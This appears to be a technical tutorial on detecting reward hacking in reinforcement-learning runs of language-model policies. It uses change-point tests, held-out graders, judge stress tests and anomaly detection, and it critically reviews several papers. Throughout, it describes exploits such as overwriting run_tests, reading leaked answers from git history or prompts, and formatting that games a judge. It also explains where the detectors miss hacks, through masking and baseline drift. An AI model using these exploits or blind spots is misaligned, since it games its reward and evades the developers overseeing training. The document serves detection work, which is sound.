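Training software already plots several numbers at every step, so an alarm based on them needs almost no extra computation. Questioning the policy about its tests, as Beigi and colleagues did, takes more computation at every checkpoint. But each point on a curve reduces 256 rollouts to one number. An alarm has to distinguish a small, lasting shift from the noise between steps, and then someone has to find out whether the shift is an exploit or real progress.

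### What each curve can show

Most dashboards include some version of the seven curves below. *Entropy* measures how uncertain the policy is about each next token, and it falls as outputs become more alike. The distance from the starting model is usually measured as a *KL divergence*, which grows as the policy produces more outputs that the starting model would rarely produce. The gradient norm is the size of the update before the software limits it.

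| Curve | What a change can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | More attempts pass the grader | Whether the passes are honest |
| Spread of reward | Attempts at the same task score more alike, or less | Whether attempts that agree are all right, all wrong or all hacks |
| Entropy | The policy is settling on fewer ways to answer | Whether it has settled on a good method or an exploit |
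| Distance from the starting model | Behaviour is moving quickly | Which behaviour, and whether it is worse |
| Gradient norm | An update is unusually large | Whether the cause is a new exploit, a new skill or a numerical fault |
| Response length | The policy is skipping work or padding | Whether shorter answers are lazy or efficient |
| Held-out score | Reward and performance are separating | Anything that happens between two evaluations |

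Mean reward is the curve people watch most, but it is poor at revealing an early exploit. With a 39% pass rate, the average of 256 independent attempts has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points from chance alone. If 2% of attempts turn from failures into hacks, the average rises by only 2 points. The real noise is larger because each step of the running example has only 16 tasks, and some are much harder than others.

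The spread of reward can stay almost constant even when hacking increases sharply. With scores of 0 and 1, the standard deviation across a batch depends only on the mean $m$ and equals $\sqrt{m(1-m)}$. When 60 failures become hacks and the mean rises from 39% to 62.5%, the standard deviation only falls from 0.488 to 0.484. The spread within each task's group is more informative because it falls to zero once all 16 attempts score the same, but by then the exploit already dominates that task.

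In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about runs that broke on one or a few GPUs, Verma (2026) reports that most failed runs showed warning signs 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve visibly broke. For dashboards, Verma suggests intervening when entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten consecutive steps, setting a KL divergence threshold of about 0.5, and limiting the gradient norm to 1.0. When a model hacks the reward with repetitive text, the reward stays flat or rises while KL divergence rises and an independent judge's score falls, usually between steps 50 and 150.

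Verma calls these thresholds starting points and tells readers to measure their own. They come from experience with particular runs and come without a false-alarm rate. The entropy threshold also mainly warns of a different failure, in which the policy stops exploring and its reward eventually collapses. When reward hacking breaks out, the reward keeps rising, so there may be no visible break to warn of in advance.

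Requiring entropy to stay below a threshold for ten consecutive steps guards against noise, but a single step above the threshold restarts the count. If each step independently has an 80% chance of being below the threshold, it takes about 42 steps on average to get ten in a row. A better rule would let a step above the threshold reduce the accumulated evidence without erasing it.

### The cumulative-sum test

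The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, does this. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for quality control in factories, where a machine might start to produce slightly more defective parts. The account in TU Berlin's *CUSUM and Change Detection*, a teaching page, starts from two probability distributions. Observations follow $f_0$ before an unknown step and $f_1$ after it. Each observation $y$ contributes the log-likelihood ratio

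$$\ell(y)=\ln\frac{f_1(y)}{f_0(y)},$$

which is positive when the change makes $y$ more likely and negative when it makes $y$ less likely.

If the developer knew that a change might have happened at step $k$, the evidence for it at step $n$ would be the sum of the ratios from $k$ to $n$. Since $k$ is unknown, the test takes the largest such sum over all possible starting steps, or zero if every sum is negative. There is no need to recompute them all, because each sum that ends at step $n$ is the newest ratio added to a sum that ended one step earlier. The whole test therefore fits in one line:

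$$S_n=\max\bigl(0,\;S_{n-1}+\ell(y_n)\bigr), \qquad S_0=0.$$

The alarm sounds when $S_n$ reaches a threshold $h$. Before a change, the ratios are negative on average, and $S_n$ keeps returning to zero. Afterwards it rises by an average of $D$ per step, where $D$ is the KL divergence of $f_1$ from $f_0$, so the delay is roughly

$$\text{delay}\approx \frac{h}{D}.$$

The average interval between false alarms grows at least exponentially with $h$. As long as nothing has changed, the likelihood ratio computed from any fixed starting step averages 1 at every later step. The chance that this nonnegative ratio ever reaches $e^h$ is at most $e^{-h}$. Each step adds one new starting point, so false alarms come on average at least $e^h$ steps apart. Raising $h$ by one unit adds $1/D$ steps of delay but multiplies this lower bound on the average interval by about 2.7.

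The method works so well because raising the alarm threshold increases the detection delay only linearly but increases the average time between false alarms exponentially. TU Berlin cites proofs by Lorden in 1971 and Moustakides in 1986 that no other procedure with the same false-alarm rate has a shorter worst-case average delay. The proofs assume independent observations and known distributions before and after the change, and training runs meet neither assumption.

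### An outbreak in 2% of rollouts

The best curve for this test in the running example is one that the developer has to add, the share of rollouts that a detector flags. With a false-positive rate of 5% and a recall of 70%, an honest step has 12.8 flags on average. If 2% of rollouts hack, the flag rate becomes

$$0.98\times 5\% + 0.02\times 70\% = 6.3\%,$$

or 16.1 flags per step. The standard deviation of the count is about 3.5, so nobody could see three extra flags in a single step.

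For a step with $X_t$ flags among 256 rollouts, the log-likelihood ratio simplifies to $0.245\,(X_t-14.4)$. The developer can therefore keep a running total of $X_t-14.4$, resetting it to zero whenever it would go negative. On average, a step without hacking lowers the total by 1.6 flags, and a step with 2% hacking raises it by 1.7. Multiplying this rise by 0.245 gives the average log-likelihood ratio per step, $D=0.42$.

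To allow at most one false alarm in 10,000 steps, the developer sets $h=\ln 10{,}000=9.2$, which corresponds to 37.6 excess flags. The delay is then $9.2/0.42$, or about 22 steps. At most about 4% of 400-step runs would have a false alarm. The bound is cautious, since TU Berlin's approximation for the average interval between false alarms, $e^h/D$, gives about 24,000 steps.

| Minimum average interval between false alarms | Threshold $h$ | Delay with 2% hacking |
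|---|---|---|
| 400 steps | 6.0 | 14 steps |
| 1,000 steps | 6.9 | 16 steps |
| 10,000 steps | 9.2 | 22 steps |
| 100,000 steps | 11.5 | 27 steps |

The older alternative, Walter Shewhart's control chart of 1931, raises an alarm whenever a single observation is more than three standard deviations from its normal value. Here that means at least 24 flags in one step, a count the average step reaches only when about 6% of rollouts hack. If 2% hack, random variation would still trigger an alarm after 29 steps on average, but the chart would also give a false alarm about once every 390 steps. Raising the threshold to 28 flags reduces false alarms to one in 10,000 steps, but the average wait to detect 2% hacking grows to about 300 steps, compared with 22 for CUSUM.

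The developer has to choose what size of outbreak to build the test for, and it makes sense to choose the smallest one worth catching. A test built for 2% hacking still catches a sudden jump to 10% in about three steps, but a test built for 10% mostly misses 2%, because its reference value is 20 flags per step and the smaller outbreak produces only 16. TU Berlin also describes a version that tests for a range of changes at once but needs more memory.

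CUSUM has a smaller advantage when hacking grows quickly. In the running example's outbreak, hacking starts to rise from 1% of rollouts at step 148. Suppose the developer calibrates the test on the flag rate before the outbreak, which is 5.65%, and tunes it to detect hacking in 3% of rollouts. With the same allowance for false alarms, the test raises an alarm at about step 181, when 5% of rollouts contain hacking. That is 26 steps before onset by the gap rule and 59 by the half rule. A single-step alarm with an equally low false-alarm rate goes off at about step 190. If the developer accepts one false alarm per run, the two methods are about equally fast.

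### Correlated attempts and a moving baseline

The 256 rollouts in a step are not independent. The 16 attempts at one task share a prompt and a difficulty, and a detector that misreads one honest solution will probably misread others like it. If $\rho$ is the correlation between flags on two attempts at the same task, the variance of the flag count grows by the factor

$$V = 1 + 15\rho.$$

Even a correlation of 0.1 gives $V=2.5$. If the developer doesn't change the threshold, false alarms occur about once every few hundred steps, or roughly once per run. To restore the original false alarm rate, the developer has to multiply the threshold by about $V$, which multiplies the detection delay by the same factor.

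| Correlation $\rho$ | Variance factor $V$ | Delay with 2% hacking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 22 steps |
| 0.05 | 1.75 | 38 steps |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 55 steps |
| 0.2 | 4 | 87 steps |

At a correlation of 0.1, the three-sigma alarm is also less sensitive, and the average step reaches the alarm's threshold only when about 10% of rollouts hack. The larger CUSUM threshold delays detection less when hacking is spreading, because the evidence accumulates faster. In the outbreak that starts at step 148, it delays the CUSUM alarm only from about step 181 to about step 190.

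A developer can estimate $\rho$ from early steps that people have checked. If attempts are independent and the flag rate is 5%, the number of flags per task has a variance of 0.76. A measured variance of 1.9 would mean $\rho = 0.1$. Flags may also be correlated from one step to the next, since each update changes the policy only slightly. This correlation raises the false-alarm rate in the same way.

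Slow drift in the honest flag rate does more damage, because raising the threshold does little to prevent the false alarms it causes. Suppose the rate rises from 5% to 5.63% because the policy writes longer programs, which the detector wrongly flags more often. The average step now has 14.4 flags, exactly the reference value, so the total fluctuates instead of falling back to zero. It reaches the threshold every 100 to 130 steps on average, causing three or four false alarms per run instead of one in 25 runs. If the honest rate reaches 6.3%, the flag count alone cannot distinguish the drift from an outbreak in 2% of rollouts.

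Downward drift hides real hacking. If the honest rate falls to 4%, hacking that starts in 2% of rollouts raises the flag rate only to 5.3%. That is still below the reference value, so the total keeps returning to zero.

Re-estimating the baseline from recent steps can fix this, but a slow outbreak then becomes part of the baseline. In CHERRL's format run, the shortcut took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30% of answers. An average over the previous 20 steps would trail such a rise by less than one percentage point, which is too small a gap for the test in the running example to accumulate. A developer can run a second test against a fixed baseline from the start of the run, but someone will then have to read a few flagged rollouts each time the two tests disagree.

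### An image model whose reward curves gave no warning

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, looked for signs of reward hacking in the reward statistics. They trained an image generator against four reward models at once. Human experts judged that reward hacking caused by one of them, HPS, began at step 200. Every 100 steps, the researchers generated 50 images for the same prompt and computed each reward's mean, standard deviation and KL divergence from a reference distribution.

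Neither the mean nor the standard deviation showed a clear anomaly at step 200. The KL divergence jumped from 9.2 to 20.0 for HPS, but it also jumped for the other three rewards, so the jump could not show which reward was responsible. The HPS divergence had dropped to 5.3 by step 300, when, according to the researchers, reward hacking was already present. They conclude that these statistics show no reliable pattern.

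The KL spike is more encouraging than that conclusion for a developer who wants only an alarm. But the evidence is only five measurements of one prompt, with no healthy run for comparison. The HPS divergence was also almost as high again at step 500 (19.6) as at step 200. The average scores changed too slowly for a test for sudden jumps to detect. The score from CLIP, a model that rates how well an image matches its prompt, fell at every measurement, from 0.288 to 0.159, while another reward barely changed. A cumulative test might detect such a decline, but it might also detect similar declines in healthy runs.

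The average HPS score fell throughout, which is strange for a reward that the model was supposedly exploiting. In a coding run, a policy that overwrites its tests raises its reward, so this result is weak evidence about language models. It does show how much the choice of prompts matters. At step 300, average CLIP scores for three prompts were 0.22, 0.14 and 0.30, so a curve built from different prompts at each step will move even when the model does not change. Scoring the same fixed tasks each time, or subtracting each task's own past average, removes much of this noise.

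### When the policy really has improved

The most important false alarm comes from a real jump in ability. A policy that finds a better way to solve problems earns more reward, moves away from the starting model and may change its response length within a few dozen steps. An exploit can cause the same changes. If the better method comes with an unfamiliar style, the flag rate can rise too.

Steep rises are normal even in uneventful training. Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable GRPO*, trained three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on grade-school arithmetic problems, with a common method that compares attempts at the same task. Their reward curves had a slow start, a rapid middle phase and a plateau, and followed the formula

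$$R(t)=R_\infty-(R_\infty-R_0)(1+\omega t)e^{-\omega t}$$

closely, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.91. Here $R_0$ is the starting reward, $R_\infty$ the plateau and $1/\omega$ the step at which the curve is steepest. A run that goes from 20% to 60% and is steepest at step 50 gains 14 percentage points between steps 25 and 75 without any exploit. A CUSUM on mean reward that assumes a flat baseline would sound in every such run.

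Testing for departures from the expected curve would help, but calculating that curve requires the plateau's value, which a developer knows only once the run has levelled off. An exploit that spreads smoothly could also produce the expected curve, so a good fit doesn't rule out reward hacking.

Ghosh and colleagues instead compare training reward with the score on held-out problems. They put both on a scale from 0 at the start to 1 at the plateau and plot one against the other. If the two improve together, the points lie on the diagonal. They also estimate $\lambda$, the rate at which each score closes the remaining distance to its plateau, over a moving window, and take the ratio

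$$\kappa(t)=\frac{\lambda_{\text{held-out}}(t)}{|\lambda_{\text{train}}(t)|}.$$

A ratio near 1 means the two scores are approaching their plateaus at the same pace. Ghosh and colleagues interpret a ratio falling towards 0 as a sign of reward hacking. With 4 attempts per problem, the ratio stayed below 1 throughout training for two of the three models. In the cleanest run, which used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 16 attempts per problem, it stayed near 1 for the middle 80% of training. The ratio can spike late in a run because the training rate approaches zero, and the researchers warn against interpreting those spikes.

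It is doubtful that the two models with low ratios were hacking. The training reward checked the final answer against the correct one, which leaves much less to exploit than `run_tests` does. A policy that learns the training problems better than new ones would produce the same gap. The comparison also uses plateaus from fitting the formula to the held-out curves, and the fits for those runs are poor, with an $R^2$ of about 0.55 to 0.69. The researchers attribute the poor fits to sparse evaluation.

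Evaluating every 100 steps, as they did, would be too slow for the running example. A 400-step run would have about four held-out scores, and hacking goes from 1% to 50% of rollouts in 92 steps, so that rise could fall entirely between two scores.

Held-out tasks also won't reveal an exploit if their grader has the same flaw. A policy that has learned to write an empty `run_tests` will do so on new problems too, so the training and held-out scores will rise together. The developer needs a held-out *grader* to separate an exploit from a real gain, such as a stricter set of tests not used in training.

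A held-out grader needs few rollouts to detect hacking once it is widespread. When hacks have raised the pass rate from 39% to 62.5%, 37.5% of passes are false. If the grader's hidden tests catch every hack, ten randomly chosen passes will include at least one failure 99% of the time. When 2% of rollouts are hacks, only about 5% of passes are false, and it takes about 60 passes to find one with 95% confidence. Honest solutions sometimes fail stricter tests too, so the failure rate should be compared with the rate before the jump.

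Even when the reward rises while the held-out score falls, the cause may not be reward hacking. Verma describes runs in which the software formatted prompts differently for training and evaluation, so the policy did badly at evaluation for reasons unrelated to the reward. The sign was that many answers were badly formatted at evaluation and none were in training. In another failure, the software mistakenly trained the policy to reproduce the output of its tools, which lowered the held-out score. A quick look at the prompts and a few answers would expose either fault before anyone rolled back the run.

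### Stress-testing the evaluator

Hidden unit tests are not available when a language model is the judge. In *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) propose changing the answer and checking how its score changes. If an answer loses much of its score when its headings and bullet points are removed but its meaning stays the same, the policy was probably earning reward for formatting.

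For an answer $y$, the researchers make five versions with different formatting and the same content, and five that paraphrase or condense the content but keep the formatting. Automatic checks reject versions that stray too far from the original meaning. $\Delta_{\text{fmt}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{cnt}}$ are the average drops in the judge's score for the two sets, and the test statistic is

$$G(y)=\frac{\Delta_{\text{fmt}}(y)}{\Delta_{\text{fmt}}(y)+\Delta_{\text{cnt}}(y)+\epsilon},$$

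where $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero. The test flags the answer if $G$ exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set at 0.6.

In one of their examples, the judge gave a repetitive but heavily formatted answer 8.2 out of 10, while people gave it 5.1. Its score fell by 0.31 when the formatting was removed and rose by 0.12 after paraphrasing. For a clear, honest summary that people rated at 7.9, the score fell by 0.08 without the formatting and by 0.15 after paraphrasing, which gives a $G$ of 0.35. The printed formula gives 1.63 for the first answer, but the researchers state that $G$ lies between 0 and 1, so their software presumably treats negative drops as zero. A more serious problem is that a faithful paraphrase doesn't change the quality of the content, so $\Delta_{\text{cnt}}$ measures how sensitive the judge is to wording. The score of a good answer in plain words might change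 little after either edit.

The researchers fine-tuned models of 8 and 70 billion parameters on four kinds of task, using two training methods and two judges, and collected human ratings of 1,200 pairs of responses. They report a precision of 74.2%, a recall of 78.6% and a false-positive rate of 6.2%. The precision and recall match the best of their eight combinations of task and judge, summarisation with GPT-4 as the judge. In their test of each component, the full system has a precision of 71.7% and a recall of 75.2%, close to the average over all eight. These figures are for three detectors working together. One is the stress test, another tracks how well the judge agrees with people, and the third tracks whether correct answers rest on valid reasoning. Removing the stress test lowers the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.734 to 0.694.

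About 17% of the rated responses were gaming the judge. If only 2% were, precision would fall to about 21%, but the flag rate would still be a good input for CUSUM. With 256 independent rollouts per step and one false alarm per 10,000 steps, CUSUM would detect the change after about 21 steps, almost the same delay as in the running example. However, judging ten altered versions of every rollout would add 2,560 judgements per step. It seems more sensible to watch a curve that takes less compute and apply the stress test to a sample of rollouts once that curve moves.

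In runs with ten checkpoints, the system gave its warning a median of three checkpoints before people noticed a decline in quality. That would be 120 steps in a 400-step run with evenly spaced checkpoints. However, the researchers count a decline as noticeable only when people prefer the model's answers less than half the time, which may happen long after the policy has started to exploit the judge. The reported triggers also come from tracking agreement with people, which fell from a correlation of 0.84 to 0.61 for GPT-4. The researchers write that monitoring needs no new human labels after calibration, but it is hard to see how a team could track that agreement without them.

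The paper also reports a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7% on 2,156 episodes from games, simulated robots and other small environments. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) released a preprint in July 2025 that attributed these figures to an ensemble of six detectors, one for each category of hacking. A second version in January 2026, under the published paper's title, attributed the same figures on the same number of episodes to the stress test. The published paper still lists six detectors in the ensemble for these environments, so the figures probably describe that ensemble rather than the stress test alone.

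In the language-model experiments, the stress test missed most exploits that survive reformatting. It caught 14% of confident fabrications, 12% of answers that flattered the user's opinion and 18% of invented citations, against 76% of exploits that depended on formatting. Tracking agreement with people caught 67 to 71% of the first three kinds. Gaming was also harder to recognise in instruction-following tasks, where adding a heading may be a real improvement.

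Rearranging a program's text would not expose an empty `run_tests` either, because the exploit would still work. The corresponding stress test for code would change something that a correct program can handle and the exploit cannot, for example by replacing the policy's `run_tests` with a trusted version and supplying new inputs. This makes the stress test a held-out grader, which can miss rollouts in which the policy overwrote the tests but also solved the task.

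## Finding unusual rollouts and checkpoints without labels

Replacing `run_tests` with a trusted version works only if the developer already suspects `run_tests`. Many exploits depend on a flaw nobody has thought of. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on a reinforcement learning run across many environments, describes audits before training, followed by 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories during the run. Some fixes repaired broken tasks, but others closed leaks. One coding environment revealed the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another exposed the correct fix through git history, the record of a project's earlier versions. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) argues that checks made before training examine only the starting policy, so they miss flaws that surface after tens of updates.

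A capable language model can also miss an exploit that nobody has described to it. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) showed Claude Opus 4.6 an action in which a coding agent searched git history for the correct fix. The model described this as a routine investigation step and identified the problem only after receiving a report about the exploit.

Fraud analysts have the same difficulty with new schemes. Their *unsupervised* methods score how unusual each case is without using examples of fraud, and a person then decides what the unusual cases mean.

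### Four methods and their counterparts in a training run

An *isolation forest* cuts the data at random. It takes a sample of rollouts, picks a feature such as length, picks a random value between the smallest and largest in the sample, and splits the sample there. It then splits each part in the same way until every rollout is alone. A rollout far from the others usually ends up alone after a few cuts. The forest repeats this with many trees, and the average number of cuts $\bar h(x)$ gives the score

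$$s(x)=2^{-\bar h(x)/c(n)}, \qquad c(n)=2H_{n-1}-\frac{2(n-1)}{n},$$

where $n$ is the sample size and $H_k = 1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1k$. Since $c(n)$ is roughly the number of cuts an ordinary rollout needs, ordinary rollouts score near 0.5 and very unusual ones near 1. The usual sample size is 256, which happens to be one batch in the running example, and $c(256)$ is 10.2.

The *local outlier factor* compares how crowded a rollout's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are. If $N_k(x)$ is the set of its $k$ nearest neighbours and $\rho$ is the density around a point, roughly one over the average distance to its neighbours, then

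$$\text{LOF}_k(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(x)}\frac{\rho(o)}{\rho(x)}.$$

A value near 1 is ordinary, and a value of 3 means that the area around a rollout's neighbours is three times as crowded as the area around the rollout itself. Comparing each rollout with its neighbours helps when a batch mixes very different tasks. A rollout with 200 tool calls is far from a short maths answer, but it is ordinary among other attempts to repair a large program.

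In 2001, the statisticians Richard Bolton and David Hand proposed two methods that follow accounts over time. *Peer group analysis* finds the accounts that used to behave most like a given account, and flags that account when it starts to behave differently from them. *Break point analysis* compares an account's recent transactions with its own earlier ones.

A rollout in a training run corresponds to a transaction in fraud detection. An environment or a group of similar tasks usually corresponds best to a customer, because a single task produces too few rollouts to follow. With a pool of 992 problems and 16 tasks per step, each task comes up only once every 62 steps, which is not often enough to follow a 92-step outbreak like the one in the running example.

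| Method | Customer | Transaction | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | The policy at one step | One rollout | Exploits that are ordinary on every feature taken singly |
| Local outlier factor | A group of similar tasks | One rollout | Exploits with at least $k$ near-copies |
| Peer group analysis | One environment among similar ones | One rollout in it | Exploits that spread through all the peers together |
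| Break point analysis | One environment over time | One rollout in it | Exploits that were there from the start |

Suppose one code repository and its 20 closest peers all had pass rates near 25% early in the run. By step 200 the peers average 32%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, while this repository is at 70%, or 7.6 standard deviations above the peer average. A leak such as an exposed git history is a plausible reason. A real gain in coding ability would have raised the peers too, so peer group analysis avoids the false alarms that such gains cause in any test on mean reward. But an empty `run_tests` works in every repository, so it also raises the peers, and peer group analysis would miss it. Break point analysis would detect that rise, along with every real improvement.

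### Choosing the features

Raw reward is a poor feature because many honest attempts also pass. Reward relative to the task's difficulty is better. If a task's past pass rate is $p$, a new pass carries $-\log_2 p$ bits of surprise, which is 5.6 bits at a pass rate of 2% and 0.5 bits at 70%. This feature also highlights lone successes on hard tasks, which change the policy most.

Length and the number of tool calls should likewise be measured relative to what is normal for the task. The useful file features are whether the policy wrote to a test file, read git history or opened anything outside the task's directory. Adding dozens of other features weakens an isolation forest, because if a hack is unusual on only one of 50 features, only about one cut in 50 uses that feature.

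Text needs more preparation because transcripts differ mainly in what the task is about. Zhong and colleagues have a language model summarise each tool call in two short lines, one for the action and one for its apparent purpose, without naming any library or file. In one test, a reviewer following the method's suggested order reached the first exploit after 3 actions with these summaries and after 31 without them.

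The policy's activations may hold information that the transcript lacks, but how much they help depends on the exploit. In the forum post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, a classifier on activations detected a hack almost perfectly. The policy had copied a value from the prompt, so anyone reading the answer could have seen the hack too.

### When the exploit becomes normal

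Suppose honest attempts in the running example take 20 to 30 tool calls, with counts spread evenly over that range, and a hack takes 3. An isolation forest uses only this feature to score a batch of 256 rollouts, one of which is a hack. The first cut has a 17/27 (63%) chance of falling between 3 and 20, which isolates the hack immediately. On average, isolating the hack takes $1+\ln(27/17)=1.46$ cuts, which gives it a score of 0.91. Honest rollouts score 0.47 on average.

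No cut can separate hacks that all have 3 tool calls. The standard algorithm adds $c(m)$ to the count for a group of $m$ identical cases, as though it had gone on splitting them, so the score of each hack becomes

$$s = 2^{-(1.46+c(m))/10.2}.$$

| Hacks in the batch | Score of a hack | Score of the average honest rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| 5 (2%) | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| 26 (10%) | 0.62 | 0.48 |
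| 64 (25%) | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| 128 (50%) | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 192 (75%) | 0.47 | 0.57 |

Statisticians call this *masking*, and it begins long before hacks are the majority. When hacks make up 10% of a batch, they score below the most unusual honest rollouts, which reach about 0.64. The outbreak in the running example reaches 10% at about step 196, 11 steps before the earliest onset date. Once hacks make up half the batch, a reviewer who reads the highest-scoring rollouts will see mostly honest work. The local outlier factor fails at a similar point. With $k=20$, once a batch contains 21 nearly identical hacks (8%), the 20 nearest neighbours of each hack are all hacks, so each gets a normal score of about 1.

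The developer can fix this by comparing new rollouts with a fixed set from a trusted early checkpoint. But if the developer builds an isolation forest's trees from honest reference rollouts alone, no cut falls below 20 tool calls, so a new rollout with 3 calls gets the same score of 0.66 as one with 20. Adding each new rollout separately to 255 reference rollouts before building the trees restores the score of 0.91, however many hacks the current batch contains. Two or three hacks among the reference rollouts lower a new hack's score only to about 0.8.

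A fixed reference has the opposite weakness, because it can flag a policy that has legitimately become more efficient. If the policy learns to solve a task in 15 calls without hacking, that rollout scores 0.87, only slightly below a hack. Someone then has to read a few such rollouts and, if they are legitimate, add them to the reference. As with a moving baseline for CUSUM, each addition could make an exploit that develops gradually harder to detect.

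### Polynomaly and the trusted policy

Polynomaly, an anomaly-detection task from 2022, is based on comparison with a trusted policy and predates most work on reward hacking in language models. It came out of experiments in which agents were trained on flawed rewards in simulated environments. The agents' capability varied with model size, training time, the resolution of their actions and the noise in their observations. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward. In some cases, agents past a certain capability switched to a qualitatively different behaviour, and the true reward dropped sharply.

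Such a jump is hard to predict by extrapolating from weaker agents. Polynomaly therefore gives the detector a trusted policy and an unknown one, and the detector has to judge whether the unknown policy is behaving aberrantly. The baseline detectors measured the distance between the two policies' action probabilities. In a language-model run, the trusted policy is an early checkpoint and the unknown policy is the current one.

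Measuring distance alone transfers poorly to language models, because the KL divergence also grows when a model learns without hacking. Later methods measure distance in a space where learning without hacking causes little movement, or measure a behaviour that should differ between hacks and legitimate solutions.

### Outliers inside a reward model

The first approach uses a reward model, which imitates human ratings. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train one called InfoRM with a deliberately narrow internal representation. If $X$ is the response, $S$ its representation and $Y$ the human preference, training maximises

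$$I(S;Y)-\beta\, I(X;S\mid Y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The first term keeps whatever predicts the preference. The second discards other details of the response, with $\beta$ setting how strictly.

The researchers compare each new response with responses from the model before reinforcement learning. If those earlier responses have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ in the narrow representation, the distance of a new one is

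$$D(s)=\sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)}.$$

This *Mahalanobis distance* gives more weight to deviations in directions in which the earlier responses varied little. Across four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and 15 datasets, normal responses from the trained policy stayed close to the earlier ones, while responses that GPT-4 labelled as reward hacking were much further away.

If the earlier responses follow a multivariate normal distribution, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution. Each response then has a *p*-value, the probability that an ordinary response would lie at least that far out. Miao and colleagues flag a response when its *p*-value is below a threshold such as 0.01. They call the share of flagged responses the *Mahalanobis Outlier Probability* and propose stopping training early when it rises.

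If representations are normally distributed, a threshold of 0.01 gives a false-positive rate of 1%, or 2.6 flags in an honest step of the running example. If the method also caught 70% of hacks, which is only an assumption, CUSUM would take about 5 steps to detect hacking that occurs in 2% of independent rollouts, compared with 22 steps at a false-positive rate of 5%. But real representations may have extreme values more often than a normal distribution does, which would raise the false-positive rate. The rate also rises if honest responses drift. A developer should count flags on held-out responses from the trusted checkpoint before relying on the 1% figure.

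*InfoRM* (2024) introduced an earlier measure from the same line of work, the *Cluster Separation Index*, which detects groups of outliers. It is computed by clustering the policy's current outputs in the narrow representation, measuring the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest output of the starting model, and combining these distances into one number. The index rose abruptly when outliers appeared. Because it measures distance from the starting model, a large cluster of hacks still counts as distant, so masking is less of a concern.

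Both measures depend on InfoRM's narrow representation. In ordinary reward models, outliers corresponded only weakly to reward hacking. A coding run scored by unit tests also has no reward model to inspect. A developer could train one just for monitoring, but it is an open question whether an empty `run_tests` would be an outlier in it, because human preferences between programs may have little to do with how the tests work.

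### Measuring how much reasoning the reward needed

Exploiting a reward usually takes less work than doing the task. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference in TRACE, a test for policies that write out their reasoning before they answer. TRACE cuts the reasoning off at several points, forces an answer at each one, and records the average proxy reward. The score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of reasoning kept. A hack can score higher than an honest solution because it can earn its reward almost at once, while an honest solution earns it only near the end. The length of the reasoning is a poor measure of the work done, because a policy can write a long justification for an answer it already has.

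The researchers planted loopholes in maths and coding tasks. In one maths version, the correct answer appeared in the prompt disguised as the problem's ID number. In another, the grader accepted any negative number, and the policy learned to reason normally and put a minus sign in front of its answer. To label the hacks, the researchers checked whether a response still earned its reward after they gave the policy a wrong hint or repaired the grader.

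With the hidden ID, TRACE reached an F1 score near 1.0 on a 3-billion-parameter policy, while a 72-billion-parameter model that read the policy's reasoning reached about 0.7. On coding tasks with the solution in the prompt, TRACE scored about 0.6 and a model that read the reasoning scored under 0.1. In a more realistic setup, where only part of the training data had a loophole, TRACE's F1 score rose above 0.8 once hacking appeared. Over the same runs, reasoning length and KL divergence changed in similar ways whether or not the policy was hacking.

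TRACE can also help find the flaw. After hacking began, the scores of responses in the mixed run fell into two groups. The researchers separated them with *k-means*, an algorithm that divides cases into a chosen number of clusters, and asked a language model to compare the two. The model correctly identified the problem ID as the leak. The same comparison failed when the groups came from a monitor that read the reasoning.

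The published results do not include a false-positive rate, and F1 is a poor substitute because it changes with the base rate. A detector with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate has an F1 of 0.90 when half the cases are hacks, but only 0.26 when 2% are. The threshold is also a concern because TRACE flags any response that scores above the starting policy's average. If those scores are roughly symmetrical, about half of the starting policy's own responses would count as hacks. The researchers expect honest scores to fall as the policy moves on to harder problems that need more reasoning. But easy problems stay in the task pool, so a high percentile of the starting policy's scores looks like a safer threshold. The researchers list this option but have not yet tested it.

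Masking can also occur when the starting policy already uses the leaked answers, because its average score is then high and later hacks look normal. Overthinking, in which a policy keeps reasoning after it has found the answer, raises the scores of honest rollouts. A multiple-choice question that the policy can guess also gives a high score without any exploit. One small coding policy stopped writing any reasoning when it hacked, so there was nothing to truncate. The test also needs a lot of sampling. Ten cut-off points with five answers at each would mean 12,800 extra answers for one batch of the running example, so a developer would probably apply it to a few dozen rollouts per step.

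### Clustering what agents do

Agents that use tools leave a more detailed record than a single answer does, and Hodoscope compares these records between groups. After summarising each tool call, it converts the summary into a list of numbers that places similar actions close together, and reduces the result to a two-dimensional map. For each group $g$ out of $K$, it then estimates the density $\hat f_g$ of actions at every point $p$ and subtracts the average density of the other groups:

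$$\Delta_g(p)=\hat f_g(p)-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g'\neq g}\hat f_{g'}(p).$$

Reviewers look first at the regions where $\Delta_g$ is large, which contain actions common in one group and rare in the others. The method then spreads its suggestions across the map so that reviewers don't read the same action repeatedly.

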